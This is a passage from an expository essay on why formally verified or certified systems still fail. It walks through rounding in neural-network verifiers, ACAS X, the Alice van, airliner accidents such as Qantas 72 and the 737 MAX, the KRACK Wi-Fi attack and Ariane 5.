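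One remedy is to carry an upper and a lower bound through every step, wide enough to contain any rounding error. Some incomplete verifiers already did this by 2020. But the bounds are valid only for a particular way of computing the network, and Jia and Rinard warn that switching to the Winograd method or to a less precise number format can invalidate them. In bfloat16, a low-precision format that many AI chips support, 256 + 1 rounds to 256. If a program also stores its running sums in that format, an attacker needs a weight of only 256, whereas double precision would require about 10¹⁶. A developer who verifies a network and then moves it to cheaper hardware may need a new proof, even though no weight has changed.

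Another remedy, quantisation, restricts the network to coarse values so that rounding errors can be recognised and removed. If every exact result is a multiple of 0.01 and the error is never more than 0.004, a computed value of 0.5973 must come from an exact result of 0.60. Any implementation that stays within the error limit will round to 0.60, so the verifier and the program get the same result. The drawback is that the network is more restricted, and Jia and Rinard noted that researchers had studied the training of such networks much less.

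Proving robustness for ε = 0.1 but claiming it only for ε = 0.09999 leaves a small margin for errors that arise when the running network differs from the verified model. If the network has not been designed to exploit these errors, the margin probably prevents most of the problems they cause, because they are tiny. It doesn't guarantee robustness, though, and it doesn't help against a network designed to amplify them.

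### ACAS X: a theorem about regions and a check of points

A similar problem arises in aircraft collision avoidance, but it involves motion rather than arithmetic. Large passenger aircraft carry TCAS, which tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. The FAA began developing ACAS X to replace it. TCAS follows geometric rules, while ACAS X looks up the situation in a huge table of scores, optimised by computer to prevent collisions without alerting pilots too often.

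Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2015), in *Formal Verification of ACAS X, an Industrial Airborne Collision Avoidance System*, analysed the table while ACAS X was still in development. Proving something about every entry directly was impracticable, so they first worked out where each piece of advice is safe. Take a pilot in level flight who is told to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, or 25 feet per second. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, about 8 feet per second squared. After t seconds, once the aircraft has reached its climb rate, it has risen by at least

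25t − 25²/(2 × 8.04) ≈ 25t − 39 feet.

The specification forbids the two aircraft from being within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally of each other at the same time. Gaining 100 feet takes about 5.6 seconds. If the aircraft approach head-on at the same height, closing at 1,000 feet per second, "climb" is safe only from about 6,050 feet away. If the pilot flies level for five seconds before reacting, the required distance is about 11,050 feet.

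The group derived such regions for all the advice in its model and used the theorem prover KeYmaera to show that following the advice inside its region prevents a near-collision. The theorem covers continuous motion and every permitted pilot response, but it assumes perfect sensors and an intruder flying straight at constant speed. *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (Cleaveland, Mitsch and Platzer, 2021) considers such restrictions on the intruder severe enough to limit what the earlier analyses guarantee in real airspace.

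The theorem establishes nothing about ACAS X until somebody compares the regions with the table. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) compared them at all 648 billion combinations of height, speed, distance and other variables for which the table stores scores. This took about eight days on a cluster of ten 48-core computers.

An aircraft is almost never exactly at one of those combinations. Beyond 1,000 feet, the stored distances are 500 feet apart. Between stored points, ACAS X blends the neighbouring scores and picks the advice with the highest result. Suppose that at one stored point "climb" scores 10, "no advice" 8 and "descend" 0, and that at the next the scores are 0, 8 and 10. The comparison covers "climb" at the first point and "descend" at the second, and both may pass. Halfway between them the blended scores are 5, 8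 and 5, so the pilot gets no advice, an outcome that was not checked at either point. The live system also adjusts the scores for nearby ground and for coordination with other aircraft, which the comparison left out.

The 2015 paper describes the comparison as transferring the safety argument to the operational system. The later paper makes a more careful claim, calling the comparison a "(thorough) test of the ACAS X logic tables, but not a verification". By that account, the safe regions are formally verified, but the table has only been tested, though on an exceptionally large scale.

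The comparison found counterexamples, stored situations in which the table's advice fell outside its safe region although other advice would have been safe. The group passed its results to the ACAS X developers. Not every counterexample needed a repair, because the regions are cautious and some advice outside them is harmless. The 2015 analysis also rejected any advice that would be unsafe if followed for ever, even where ACAS X would have corrected it seconds later. The 2016 version allows for such corrections and still found unexpected behaviour. These findings were made during development, so ACAS X is not a case of verified software failing in service.

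ACAS Xu, the variant for unmanned aircraft, has both problems. Researchers have represented its tables with neural networks and verified many properties of these networks. *Formal Verification of Neural Network Controllers for Collision-Free Flight*, by Genin, Papusha and colleagues, reports that the results cover about 50 properties and that the networks have become a standard benchmark for verifiers. One property requires that the network not raise an alert if the intruder is distant and much slower. That concerns a single decision, whereas avoiding a collision depends on a series of decisions and on how both aircraft move in between. Genin and colleagues still consider it an open question whether anyone can verify that such a system is safe. Reluplex, the tool behind many of the ACAS Xu results, also used floating-point arithmetic for speed, so the doubts about rounding apply to it too.

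### Alice's left turn

Alice was a driverless Ford van that a team from Caltech, JPL and Northrop Grumman built for the 2007 Urban Challenge, a competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency. It ran 48 programs. Mitra, Wongpiromsarn and Murray (2013) write that the team tested each component separately, against informal assumptions about the other components and the surroundings. In the qualifying trials Alice completed two tasks. The third required left turns into traffic, and there the components got into a loop:

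1. The path planner asked for a sharp left turn while the van was moving slowly.
2. To protect the steering, another part of the system limited how quickly the wheels could turn at low speed, so the van strayed from the path.
3. The obstacle-avoidance program, which braked when the van got too close to an obstacle or too far from its path, slowed it down further.
4. The planner drew a new path with an even sharper turn.

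Alice, an autonomous van, stuttered in the middle of an intersection, nearly collided with another vehicle and was out of the competition. More than 300 miles of test driving and thousands of hours of simulation had not revealed the problem. Each component did roughly what its designers intended, but the planner's designers had in effect assumed that the van could follow the paths the planner produced.

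Alice's control system had not been verified when it failed. A first version of the proof that people now associate with the van appeared the following year, in October 2008, in *Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*. Mitra and colleagues say the proof is about a corrected model of Alice.

*Verification of Periodically Controlled Hybrid Systems*, by Wongpiromsarn, Mitra and colleagues, gives the full proof that the van, Alice, stays within a fixed distance of its planned path. The model limits the steering angle to δ times the speed. With δ = 0.1 and 3 metres between the axles, a van moving at 1 m/s can turn its wheels only 0.1 radians, or 6 degrees, which gives a turning radius of 30 metres. At 5 m/s the radius is 5.5 metres. Slowing down therefore made the corner impossible for Alice, although it helps an ordinary driver round a corner.

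The theorem therefore requires conditions on the other components. The planner may command a sharp turn only after a straight stretch long enough for the van to settle on its path. The brakes may come on only above a certain speed, and must come off before the van drops below a minimum speed. These conditions trade off against each other, because sharper turns require a higher minimum speed. Wongpiromsarn and colleagues trace the design flaw to this trade-off, which the team had never quantified. The design had allowed both sharp turns and braking at low speed.

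A formal analysis before the trials might well have exposed the flaw, because the proof cannot be completed until someone states these conditions. The designers of the planner and the brakes could then have checked whether their programs met them. Verifying the components separately would not have been enough unless the requirements for each included the link between braking and steering. *Formal Verification of an Autonomous Vehicle System* split Alice's requirements by component because model checking the whole system was infeasible, but its case study examined whether the software modules had consistent information about the system's state.

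Even the corrected model omits much about the real van. It limits the angle of the wheels, while the real limit was on how fast that angle could change, a simplification that Wongpiromsarn and colleagues consider conservative. The proof also assumes that the brakes meet their condition rather than deriving this from the braking program. Taken literally, the condition means that the van never stops. To be able to make the 5.5-metre turn in the example, it must never drop below 5 m/s (18 km/h). Wongpiromsarn and colleagues say the technique extends easily to a halt at the end of a route, but an emergency stop in the middle of a junction would still break the condition on the brakes, and the theorem would no longer establish where the van might go.

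## Specifications that left out the case that occurred

Alice's designers had left important requirements unstated. Engineers who write down their requirements and implement them faithfully can still build something dangerous if the requirements leave out a situation that later arises. The best-documented examples come from airliners, because accident investigators often publish the logic of the software involved.

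### Qantas Flight 72: two spikes 1.2 seconds apart

On 7 October 2008 a Qantas Airbus A330 was cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia when its nose suddenly dropped. Passengers without seat belts hit the ceiling, and at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew were injured. According to the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's final report, *In-flight upset, 154 km west of Learmonth, WA, 7 October 2008* (2011), the flight control computers commanded the dive in response to false readings from one of the aircraft's three air data units.

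The readings concerned the angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. If it gets too steep the wing stalls, so the computers push the nose down, and for as long as they do, the pilots cannot overrule them. For most measurements the computers took the middle of the three units' values, which makes one bad value harmless. They could not do this for the angle of attack because sensors 2 and 3 sat close together on the right side of the fuselage. When the aircraft flew slightly sideways, both could be wrong in the same way and outvote sensor 1 on the left. The computers therefore used the average of readings 1 and 2, with four rules to keep out bad values:

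- If any reading differs from the middle one for more than a second, ignore that unit for the rest of the flight.
- If reading 1 or 2 differs from the middle one even briefly, keep using the last good average for 1.2 seconds.
- When the 1.2 seconds are over, accept the current average once without any check.
- Otherwise, limit how fast the average may change.

Airbus later reproduced the dive in a simulation with two false readings from unit 1.

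| Time | Unit 1 | Units 2 and 3 | Angle the computers used |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the first spike | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3° |
| 0 s | Spike | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| Within 1 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | 2.3°, held |
| 1.2 s | 50.6° | 2.3° | 26°, accepted without a check |
| About 1.6 s | 2.3° | 2.3° | Falling gradually from 26° |

The first spike was too short for the computers to reject unit 1, and the second was present at the one moment when they accepted any value. The limit on the rate of change, which normally kept spikes out, then slowed the return to the true angle. Two protections reacted to the false 26°. The stall protection moved the elevators by 4°, and the protection against a tendency to pitch up at high speed added 6°. For about 1.8 seconds the captain's pull on the stick had no effect.

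Sensor 1 was working. The processor in its unit had probably labelled an altitude value as an angle of attack. In the data format, the leading bit stands for 45° in an angle of attack and for 32,768 feet in an altitude, so the bits for 36,864 feet read as 50.625°. The recorded spikes were 50.625°, and the aircraft was flying at about 36,864 feet. The ATSB could not establish what had triggered the fault. One possible trigger was a high-energy particle hitting a chip, and Airbus also suspected radiation after an A320 upset in 2025.

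### How Airbus missed the case

The 1.2-second rule was added to repair an earlier omission. The original logic came from the A320 and had no such rule. In December 1991, on a test flight of the A340, which shares the A330's flight control system, sensors 2 and 3 were temporarily wrong at the same time, and the computers rejected sensor 1, the only correct one. Airbus redesigned the logic and decided that a manoeuvring aircraft could not safely use an old reading for longer than 1.2 seconds, so the new version had to take a fresh reading before starting another hold.

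The safety analysts considered a dive that the crew could not counteract and classed it as "hazardous", one level below "catastrophic". The only cause they found was two units giving wrong readings at once, and they calculated the chance of that as less than one in a billion per flight hour. Airbus assumed that the logic could cope with any fault in a single unit. It knew that spikes occurred but had never seen more than a few on one flight, and the supplier's analysis of how the unit could fail did not mention a stream of them.

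This was the only such dive in 28 million flight hours on the A330 and A340, a rate of about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. That is within the range regulators allowed for a hazardous event, though an estimate based on one event could easily be several times too low or too high. So the system apparently met its numerical target even though its designers had overlooked the main way it could fail.

This case counts as certified software with no known formal proof. The computers' software had to meet the highest level of DO-178A, a forerunner of DO-178C. Airbus had written the functional requirements in a graphical language with exact rules, and could generate simulators and much of the software from them automatically. The ATSB describes this as a use of formal methods, but it mentions no proof about the angle-of-attack logic. The exact language made programmers less likely to misread the 1.2-second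 rule, but it could not show that the rule was unsafe.

Airbus has since removed the 1.2-second hold and added a check for readings that keep jumping about.

### Lufthansa 2904: when is an aircraft on the ground?

On 14 September 1993 a Lufthansa A320 landed at Warsaw in heavy rain, ran off the end of the runway at 72 knots and hit an embankment. A pilot and a passenger died. The aircraft had touched down with plenty of runway left, but its software kept two of its three braking systems off for nine seconds.

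Those two systems are dangerous in the air. Ground spoilers are panels that destroy the wing's lift and put the aircraft's weight on its wheels, and thrust reversers turn the engines' thrust forward. In 1991 a reverser had deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed, and all 223 people aboard died. The A320's software therefore had to establish that the aircraft was on the ground, and it did so from the landing gear:

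spoilers allowed: both main legs compressed, or wheels on both legs turning faster than 72 knots

reversers allowed: both main legs compressed

A leg counted as compressed when it carried at least 6,300 kilograms. The threshold for both legs together was about a fifth of the aircraft's weight that day.

The crew had heard warnings of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind, and followed Lufthansa's procedure by flying about 20 knots faster than usual. They also banked to the right against an expected crosswind, but by then the wind was mostly behind them. The right wheels touched the runway 770 metres from its start. At that speed, the wings still carried most of the weight, and the left leg did not compress until the 1,525-metre mark. The wheels were not yet turning fast enough on the wet runway to satisfy the alternative condition for the spoilers, and the pilots could not override the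 logic. The ordinary wheel brakes, which also depended on wheel speed, took about four seconds longer to engage.

Once the brakes were working, the aircraft slowed by about 2.1 m/s each second. At that rate, it would have needed roughly 1,820 metres to stop from its speed at first contact, 87 m/s, and it had 2,030 metres left. The spoilers and reversers take a few seconds to deploy, which would have used up most of the difference. Braking without the delay might just have kept the aircraft on the runway, and would at least have made the impact much slower.

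The Polish investigators mainly blamed the crew's decisions and listed the braking logic as a contributing factor. The pilots had landed fast and long with a strong tailwind, which their instruments displayed, and they could have climbed away and tried again. The braking software did what its requirements specified. It, too, was certified with no public record of a formal proof.

The specification left out the case of an aircraft rolling on one main leg while its wings still carried most of its weight. One could also call this a false assumption about the environment, because the rule assumed that an aircraft on the runway would soon compress both legs. But nobody can stop pilots from touching down on one leg first in a crosswind, so the practical repair is to change the rule.

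### The 737 MAX: one sensor, many activations

Boeing's 737 MAX has larger engines than earlier 737s. The pilot and aviation writer James Albright explains in *case study lion air 610* (2019) that these engines would have made the plane unstable in some rare conditions. Boeing added a program called MCAS that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. This let Boeing avoid certifying a new type of aircraft and giving pilots extra training. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed in October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed in March 2019, killing 157.

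MCAS acted when the autopilot was off, the flaps were up and the angle of attack was high. AirInsight, an aviation news site, quotes the Indonesian investigators' finding that Boeing later extended MCAS to lower speeds and let it move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. A full movement took just over nine seconds at the low-speed rate of about 0.27 degrees per second. Pilots could interrupt it with the trim switches on the control column, but MCAS started again if the measured angle was still high five seconds after they released the switches.

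This repetition makes incomplete corrections dangerous. If the pilot reverses only 1.5 of the 2.5 degrees each time, the stabiliser is one degree too far towards nose-down after one cycle and four degrees too far after four.

MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors on each flight. On the Lion Air aircraft, that sensor was an improperly calibrated replacement, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019), and it read about 21 degrees too high. The captain countered MCAS more than 20 times before handing control to the first officer. The first officer's corrections were too small, and the aircraft dived into the sea.

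As far as anyone has shown, the MCAS code carried out its requirements correctly. Those requirements allowed MCAS to move the stabiliser repeatedly in response to one faulty sensor. Boeing's safety assessment should have caught this, but it rated an unintended movement by MCAS as "major", a level below "hazardous", and so did not have to analyse the possible causes as rigorously. Regulators tolerate a major failure up to about once in 100,000 flight hours. For a fleet of 400 aircraft that each fly eight hours a day, that rate would mean about 12 failures a year, which is acceptable only if crews can reliably deal with them.

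Following FAA guidance, Boeing assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds to a false activation of the 737 MAX's automatic trim software. The Lion Air crew took longer, according to AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy*. Boeing had not examined repeated false activations, and its simulator tests had not reproduced all the other cockpit effects of a bad sensor, such as a shaking control column and conflicting speed readings. The crew on the same aircraft's previous flight, with the same bad sensor, did switch off the electric trim and land safely, but they had help from a third pilot who happened to be in the cockpit.

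The 737 MAX also had an ordinary software fault, outside MCAS. The aircraft was supposed to warn pilots when its two angle-of-attack sensors disagreed. In 2017, Boeing discovered that the display software gave this warning only on aircraft with an optional indicator, which contradicted the requirements. Lion Air had not bought the indicator. The Indonesian investigators counted the missing warning among the contributing factors, because a warning might have led mechanics to the bad sensor after the previous flight.

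No formal proof is known to have been used in certifying the 737 MAX. The revised MCAS compares both angle-of-attack sensors and stays off if they disagree. It also activates only once each time the angle becomes too high, and pilots can always counter it with the control column. A proof that the old code met the old requirements would not have led to any of these changes.

### Do aircraft fail through requirements or code?

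Other surveys support Rushby's view that flight software fails because of its requirements rather than its code. In most of the airliner incidents in a compendium kept by the computer scientist Peter Ladkin, the software correctly carried out a requirement that was unsafe in the circumstances. In 1993 Robyn Lutz of JPL studied errors that testers had found in the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft software. Those that threatened safety came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed, or from misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the system.

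The evidence is weaker than this agreement suggests. The ATSB notes that nobody had systematically measured how often software design problems contribute to flight control incidents. "Requirements" is also a broad category, since after almost any accident someone can name a requirement that would have prevented it. The investigators accepted that the Qantas requirements looked incomplete but did not find that description very useful, because Airbus would have required the logic to withstand repeated spikes only if it had already known they were a problem.

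Coding errors do get through certification. Andy German reported that static analysis had found no significant difference in the rate of anomalies between Level A software and the less critical Level B. Few incidents result from these anomalies, so most of them must be harmless or very rarely matter.

Rushby's claim has a few possible counterexamples. In August 2005 a Malaysia Airlines Boeing 777 pitched up without any command near Perth, after its air data unit used readings from a broken accelerometer. The unit had stopped using that accelerometer years earlier, but started using it again when another one failed. It seems unlikely that anyone wrote a requirement for this, although the ATSB classifies the case as a requirements problem. In 2015 the FAA warned that a Boeing 787 could lose all its AC electrical power if its generator control units stayed on for 248 days. A counter of hundredths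 of a second reaches 2³¹ and overflows after that long, which is a classic programming error. Boeing found the problem in the laboratory, so it caused no accident.

The missing sensor warning on the 737 MAX is the clearest counterexample to Rushby's claim, because the software contradicted a written requirement and investigators linked the error to a fatal crash. The error became known after Rushby made the claim, which still seems right for most incidents, but "none" is too strong.

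Checking code is still worthwhile. Coding errors cause few accidents partly because manufacturers spend so much on finding them, and they would probably cause more if manufacturers stopped. But once software has been checked this way, proving that the code meets its requirements addresses only a small share of the remaining danger.

### KRACK: a correct proof that omitted reinstallation

Wi-Fi is an example where a proof did exist. Under WPA2, for many years the standard protection for wireless networks, a laptop and an access point begin each connection by exchanging four messages. This four-way handshake confirms that both have the network's secret and gives them a fresh key for the session. In 2005 Changhua He, John Mitchell and colleagues at Stanford proved, for a mathematical model of the handshake, that outsiders cannot learn the key and that each side is communicating with its intended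 partner. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens of KU Leuven published KRACK, which attacks the handshake without violating either of the proved properties.

The attack exploits what happens after the two sides agree on the key. The laptop numbers its packets and combines the key with each packet's number to produce a stream of random-looking bits, k. It encrypts the packet p by combining it with k bit by bit, an operation written ⊕. If two packets p₁ and p₂ ever use the same number and key, they get the same k, and an eavesdropper can cancel it out:

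(p₁ ⊕ k) ⊕ (p₂ ⊕ k) = p₁ ⊕ p₂.

Anyone who knows or can guess one of the packets can now read the other, so the laptop must never use a number twice with the same key. The attacker makes it do so as follows:

1. The laptop receives the third message of the handshake. It replies with the fourth, installs the key and starts numbering its packets from the beginning.
2. The attacker, who is relaying the traffic between the two, holds back the fourth message.
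3. The access point has received no reply, so it sends the third message again, as the standard requires.
4. The laptop installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.

The proof did not cover when or how often a device installs the key. The attack works without the attacker ever learning the key.

A device's resistance to the attack had little to do with how closely it followed the standard. The iPhones and Windows computers that Vanhoef and Piessens tested violated the standard by ignoring the repeated third message, which protected them from this version of the attack but not from some of its variants. Many Android and Linux devices fared worst because their software followed a suggestion in the standard to erase the key from memory once it was installed. When the repeated message made the software install the key again, it installed a key of all zeros.

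WPA2 counts as partly formally verified because the proof covered an abstract model of the handshake, not the software in any device. Checking devices against that model would not have caught the attack, since the model left out the step that installs the key. To catch it, the researchers would have had to extend the model and state a new property, for example that no device ever uses the same key and packet number twice.

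In 2020, Cas Cremers, Benjamin Kiesl and Niklas Medinger published a model of Wi-Fi's WPA2 protocol that included key installation and data encryption, and was detailed enough to reveal the KRACK attack. They proved that the repaired protocol resists it. A year later, Mathy Vanhoef published new attacks that exploited the way Wi-Fi splits large packets and bundles small ones.

### Ways to check a specification

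One way to check a specification is to run it before building the product. Airbus generated simulators from its requirements, and its engineers could feed in faults and watch the simulated aircraft respond. This shows whether the rules do what people want, but only in the situations tested, and nobody tested two spikes 1.2 seconds apart. The ATSB thinks this omission was almost inevitable, because engineers choose tests to confirm stated requirements and to cover known faults.

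Hazard analysis looks for dangerous situations more systematically. An engineer can start from a broken part and work out the consequences, or start from an accident and work back to its possible causes. The results depend heavily on who does the analysis. The ATSB cites NASA research in which safety engineers often drew up substantially different trees of causes for the same system. It also cites psychological research showing that people find omissions harder to detect than other mistakes. The Airbus analysts identified the kind of accident that later occurred but missed one of its causes.

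Nancy Leveson of MIT developed a method that examines commands rather than broken parts. For each command, analysts ask what would happen if it were missing, unsafe in the circumstances, badly timed, or cut short. If analysts had considered late deployment of an A320's spoilers in 1993, they could have looked for landings that delay the compression of a landing gear leg. In early trials, analysts found a larger number of dangerous scenarios with this method than with fault trees, but few people had evaluated it when the ATSB wrote about it in 2011.

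An attempted proof can also expose a hidden assumption, as it might have done with Alice. At Warsaw the purpose of the braking rule was to make the brakes available whenever the aircraft was on the runway, but the rule mentioned only legs and wheels. A proof that the rule achieves this purpose needs a further premise:

if the aircraft is on the runway, then both legs are compressed or the wheels on both sides are turning fast.

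Once somebody has written that down, a pilot can point out that it is false in a crosswind.

Model checking might have found the flaw in the Qantas logic. The ATSB was doubtful, because the automated analyses of the time started from known types of fault, usually simple and permanent ones. But engineers can also build a model in which one unit may report any value at every step. The computers took readings 25 times a second, so 1.2 seconds is 30 steps. In a simplified version of the logic, each reading is either right or wrong, and the model has to track only how long the current hold has lasted, how long unit 1 has been wrong, whether the computers have rejected it and whether they are using a false angle. That gives a few thousand states, fewer than in many of the 1997 searches of the Remote Agent. A search for a false angle caused by a single unit would quickly find that one spike at step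 0 and another at step 30 produce it.

The real logic is more complicated, and it is easy to design the right model after the accident. Still, computing power was probably not the obstacle. Airbus already believed that no single unit could cause a dive, but the ATSB found no sign that it had formally stated this belief. The investigators doubt that writing it down would have led to further tests. However, a model checker could have checked the statement against every sequence of readings, including those that no engineer had imagined.

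Some tools check a specification for completeness in a narrower sense, by confirming that it gives exactly one answer for every combination of inputs. The Warsaw rule would pass this check, and its definite answer for an aircraft with one leg compressed and slowly turning wheels is to keep the spoilers retracted.

### Why no proof shows that a specification is complete

No proof can show that a specification covers everything people need, although a single counterexample can show that it is incomplete. To attempt such a proof, somebody would have to write those needs down precisely in a second document, then prove that every system satisfying the specification also satisfies that document. But the second document is itself a specification and may also be incomplete. Checking it would require a third document, and so on. At some point people have to compare a document with what they want and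 with what happens in the world, neither of which is a mathematical object.

For some programs this hardly matters, because the need is itself close to a mathematical statement. A sorting program must return the same items in ascending order, which completely determines the output for a list of numbers. These two conditions clearly capture what sorting means, although they omit requirements such as speed and memory use. CompCert's specification is longer but similar, because it compares the compiled program with the source program.

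Nobody can briefly define a safe landing, a secure network or harm by an AI system. Engineers can only add cases as they discover them, and each addition can interact with the existing rules. Airbus added the 1.2-second hold after a test flight revealed a missing case, and the hold created another, which led to the injuries on Flight 72.

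## Operating conditions outside the assumptions

Software that works well in one vehicle can fail in another because the reasons for trusting it depended on conditions that no longer hold. The best-known example is Ariane 5, a European rocket that broke up about 40 seconds after ignition on its first flight, on 4 June 1996. The official inquiry report, *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996), traces the accident to a calculation the rocket did not need.

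### A calculation left over from Ariane 4

Ariane 5 steered using an inertial reference unit, which contained gyroscopes, accelerometers and its own computer. This unit calculated the rocket's attitude and speed and sent them to the main computer. The unit's design, especially its software, was almost the same as on the earlier Ariane 4.

Before launch, the unit must find the vertical from gravity and north from the Earth's rotation, a process called alignment. Alignment takes 45 minutes or more and makes sense only while the rocket stands still. On Ariane 4, the alignment program still kept running for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode. This let controllers restart a countdown halted in its last few seconds without realigning the unit. They used this feature once, in 1989.

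Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence from Ariane 4 and did not need its inertial reference unit to continue alignment in flight mode, but the project kept the feature so that both rockets would have the same software. Alignment continued for 50 seconds after the unit entered flight mode, three seconds before ignition. The rocket lifted off about seven seconds after ignition, so alignment was still running for about the first 40 seconds of flight.

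One of the alignment results, the horizontal bias (BH), depended on the horizontal speed that the unit sensed. Miné's lecture slides, *Introduction*, reproduce the line of code that failed. It scales BH and converts it from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which cannot exceed 32,767. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed five times as fast as Ariane 4. If BH rose in proportion to speed, it would have been only about 6,550 on Ariane 4 at the moment it passed 32,767 on Ariane 5. That would have looked like a large margin to an engineer thinking of Ariane 4.

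### Why the conversion had no protection

The developers had looked for this kind of error. They examined every operation that could raise an exception, the signal a processor gives when it cannot carry out an instruction, and found seven variables that might overflow. But extra checks take processor time, and the project had capped the workload of the unit's computer at 80%. The developers protected four variables and left three unprotected, including BH, because they believed these were physically limited or had a large margin of safety.

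This belief was true for BH on Ariane 4. But Lions found no evidence that anyone had checked it against trajectory data, and concluded that the developers had not fully understood what values BH could take after lift-off. The project partners then agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements. The source code contained no explanation of why some conversions were unprotected, which made the assumption hard for outside reviewers to find.

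All this was engineering analysis, not formal proof, so the case counts as unverified. The software had nevertheless passed many reviews and tests and had flown successfully on Ariane 4.

A more realistic test would have exposed the error. Nobody tested the unit with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, and full-flight simulations used software models instead of the real units. The project had planned to include the real units but dropped the plan in 1992, partly because it considered them already fully qualified. After the accident, investigators ran the unit's software with the actual flight trajectory and reproduced the failure.

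### How one overflow destroyed the rocket

BH had no use after lift-off, so a wrong value would probably have done no harm. But the specification required the unit to report a failure, save some data and shut down its processor after any exception. That is reasonable if exceptions come from random hardware faults, because a second unit can take over. Ariane 5 carried a second unit, but it had the same hardware and software and was making the same calculation. The backup shut down 36.7 seconds after ignition, and the active unit followed about 0.05 seconds later.

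The active unit was now sending diagnostic data, which the main computer treated as flight data. The computer swung the engine nozzles to their limits to correct a deviation that had not happened. The rocket turned more than 20 degrees away from its direction of travel, the boosters broke loose, and the self-destruct system fired.

The inquiry recommended switching off alignment at lift-off, including trajectory data in specifications, and never allowing a sensor to stop sending its best estimates. It blamed specification and design errors in the unit's software. *The Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Le Lann, 1996) disputed this and argued that the real faults lay in how the project captured the requirements set by the environment and sized its components. The two accounts agree on most of the facts, and either could explain why nobody compared BH with the new trajectory. Le Lann's account explains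 the conversion error better, since 16 bits were enough for Ariane 4, but is weaker on the shutdown, because stopping a working computer over an unneeded number was poor design on any rocket.

### What static analysis could find

A static analyser called Polyspace detected the overflow in the late 1990s, according to *Generic and specific abstract domains for static analysis by abstract interpretation* (Miné, 2013). *Space Software Validation Using Abstract Interpretation*, by Bouissou, Conquet and colleagues, reports that the French research institute INRIA built a first version of the tool around 1993 and then extended it to handle Ariane 5's programs, and that the space company Astrium later used the tool's commercial successor on all its critical software.

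If the sensor readings can take any value, such a tool computes a range for BH that extends beyond 32,767, so the tool raises an alarm at the conversion. But the developers already had BH on their list of seven risky variables, so the alarm would have given them little new information. They would still have had to decide whether BH could really get that high.

An engineer can remove such an alarm by giving the tool a narrower range of inputs. With the speeds of Ariane 4, the alarm would disappear and the result would be a correct proof about Ariane 4. Bouissou and colleagues say that engineers have to redefine the acceptable input values for each project. Using the correct values for Ariane 5 would have revealed the problem, but engineers would have needed the trajectory data that the partners had left out. The analyser Astrée also accepts "known facts" from the user and treats them as true,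 so an overconfident user could have entered "BH stays below the limit".

False alarms were another obstacle. Polyspace raised so many on floating-point calculations that Astrium abandoned a plan to use it on the safety software of the ATV, a European cargo spacecraft. A correct warning about BH might have been hard to pick out among the false ones.

Jean-Marc Jézéquel and Bertrand Meyer argued that a written precondition would have prevented the accident, because any competent team would have checked that Ariane 5 met it. *Critique of "Put it in the contract"* replies that this depends on a chain of events, each of which could have gone wrong in the Ariane project, starting with somebody writing the right condition into the code. Lions is more optimistic and thinks that a mandatory statement of the unit's operating limits would have helped to expose the conflict with Ariane 5's trajectory.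 A written limit makes it easier to ask whether a new trajectory stays within it, but answering that also requires the trajectory itself and somebody whose job is to compare the two.

### JetBlue Flight 1230

An update can also make software unsafe while the vehicle and its surroundings stay the same. On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue Airbus A320 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Cancún to Newark, in smooth air and clear weather, when its nose dropped without a command. The aircraft lost about 100 feet of altitude, according to the US investigators' account on the unofficial archive NTSB Reports. Eighteen passengers and four flight attendants suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa.

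BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, says that the aircraft's nose dropped and stayed down for four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it. JetBlue traced the movement to one of the aircraft's elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control pitch and roll. According to the notice, it probably happened while control was switching between ELACs.

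On 28 November Airbus warned airlines that one type of ELAC, the ELAC B, was vulnerable to solar flares when running software version L104. AeroInside's *Jetblue A320 near Tampa on Oct 30th 2025, inflight upset* quotes the warning that, in the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The FAA and its European counterpart, EASA, issued emergency directives the same day. EASA required airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight, which in practice meant going back to the previous software version, L103+. Airlines could first make up to three flights without passengers, but only to reach a place where the work could be done.

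*Single Event Upset*, an article from Belgium's solar data centre (SIDC), says around 6,000 aircraft were affected. Fewer than 100 were still grounded on 1 December.

### How software changes the effect of a flipped bit

Computers store numbers as bits, each a 0 or a 1. A high-energy particle that hits a chip can flip one of these bits without damaging the chip. In eight bits, the number 3 is 00000011. If a particle flips the bit worth 64, the number becomes 01000011, or 67. The error lasts until the program overwrites the number.

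Such flips are probably common. SIDC reports an estimate that aircraft memory could have about 60 errors per hour per gigabyte at the peak of a solar storm on 11 November 2025, when radiation at cruising height reached nearly ten times its normal level. If errors rise in proportion to radiation, one megabyte normally has a flip about every 170 hours. A fleet of 6,000 aircraft, each with one megabyte and eight flying hours a day, would then have nearly 300 flips a day. This figure is rough, but almost all flips must be harmless, or upsets like JetBlue's would be frequent.

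*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) describes how engineers keep errors caused by radiation harmless. Chips that resist radiation exist, but they are bigger, heavier, slower and use more power, so airliners do without them. They typically use memory that corrects its own errors, but this does not protect values inside the processor. The main defence is to have several computers do the same calculation and outvote the one that goes wrong.

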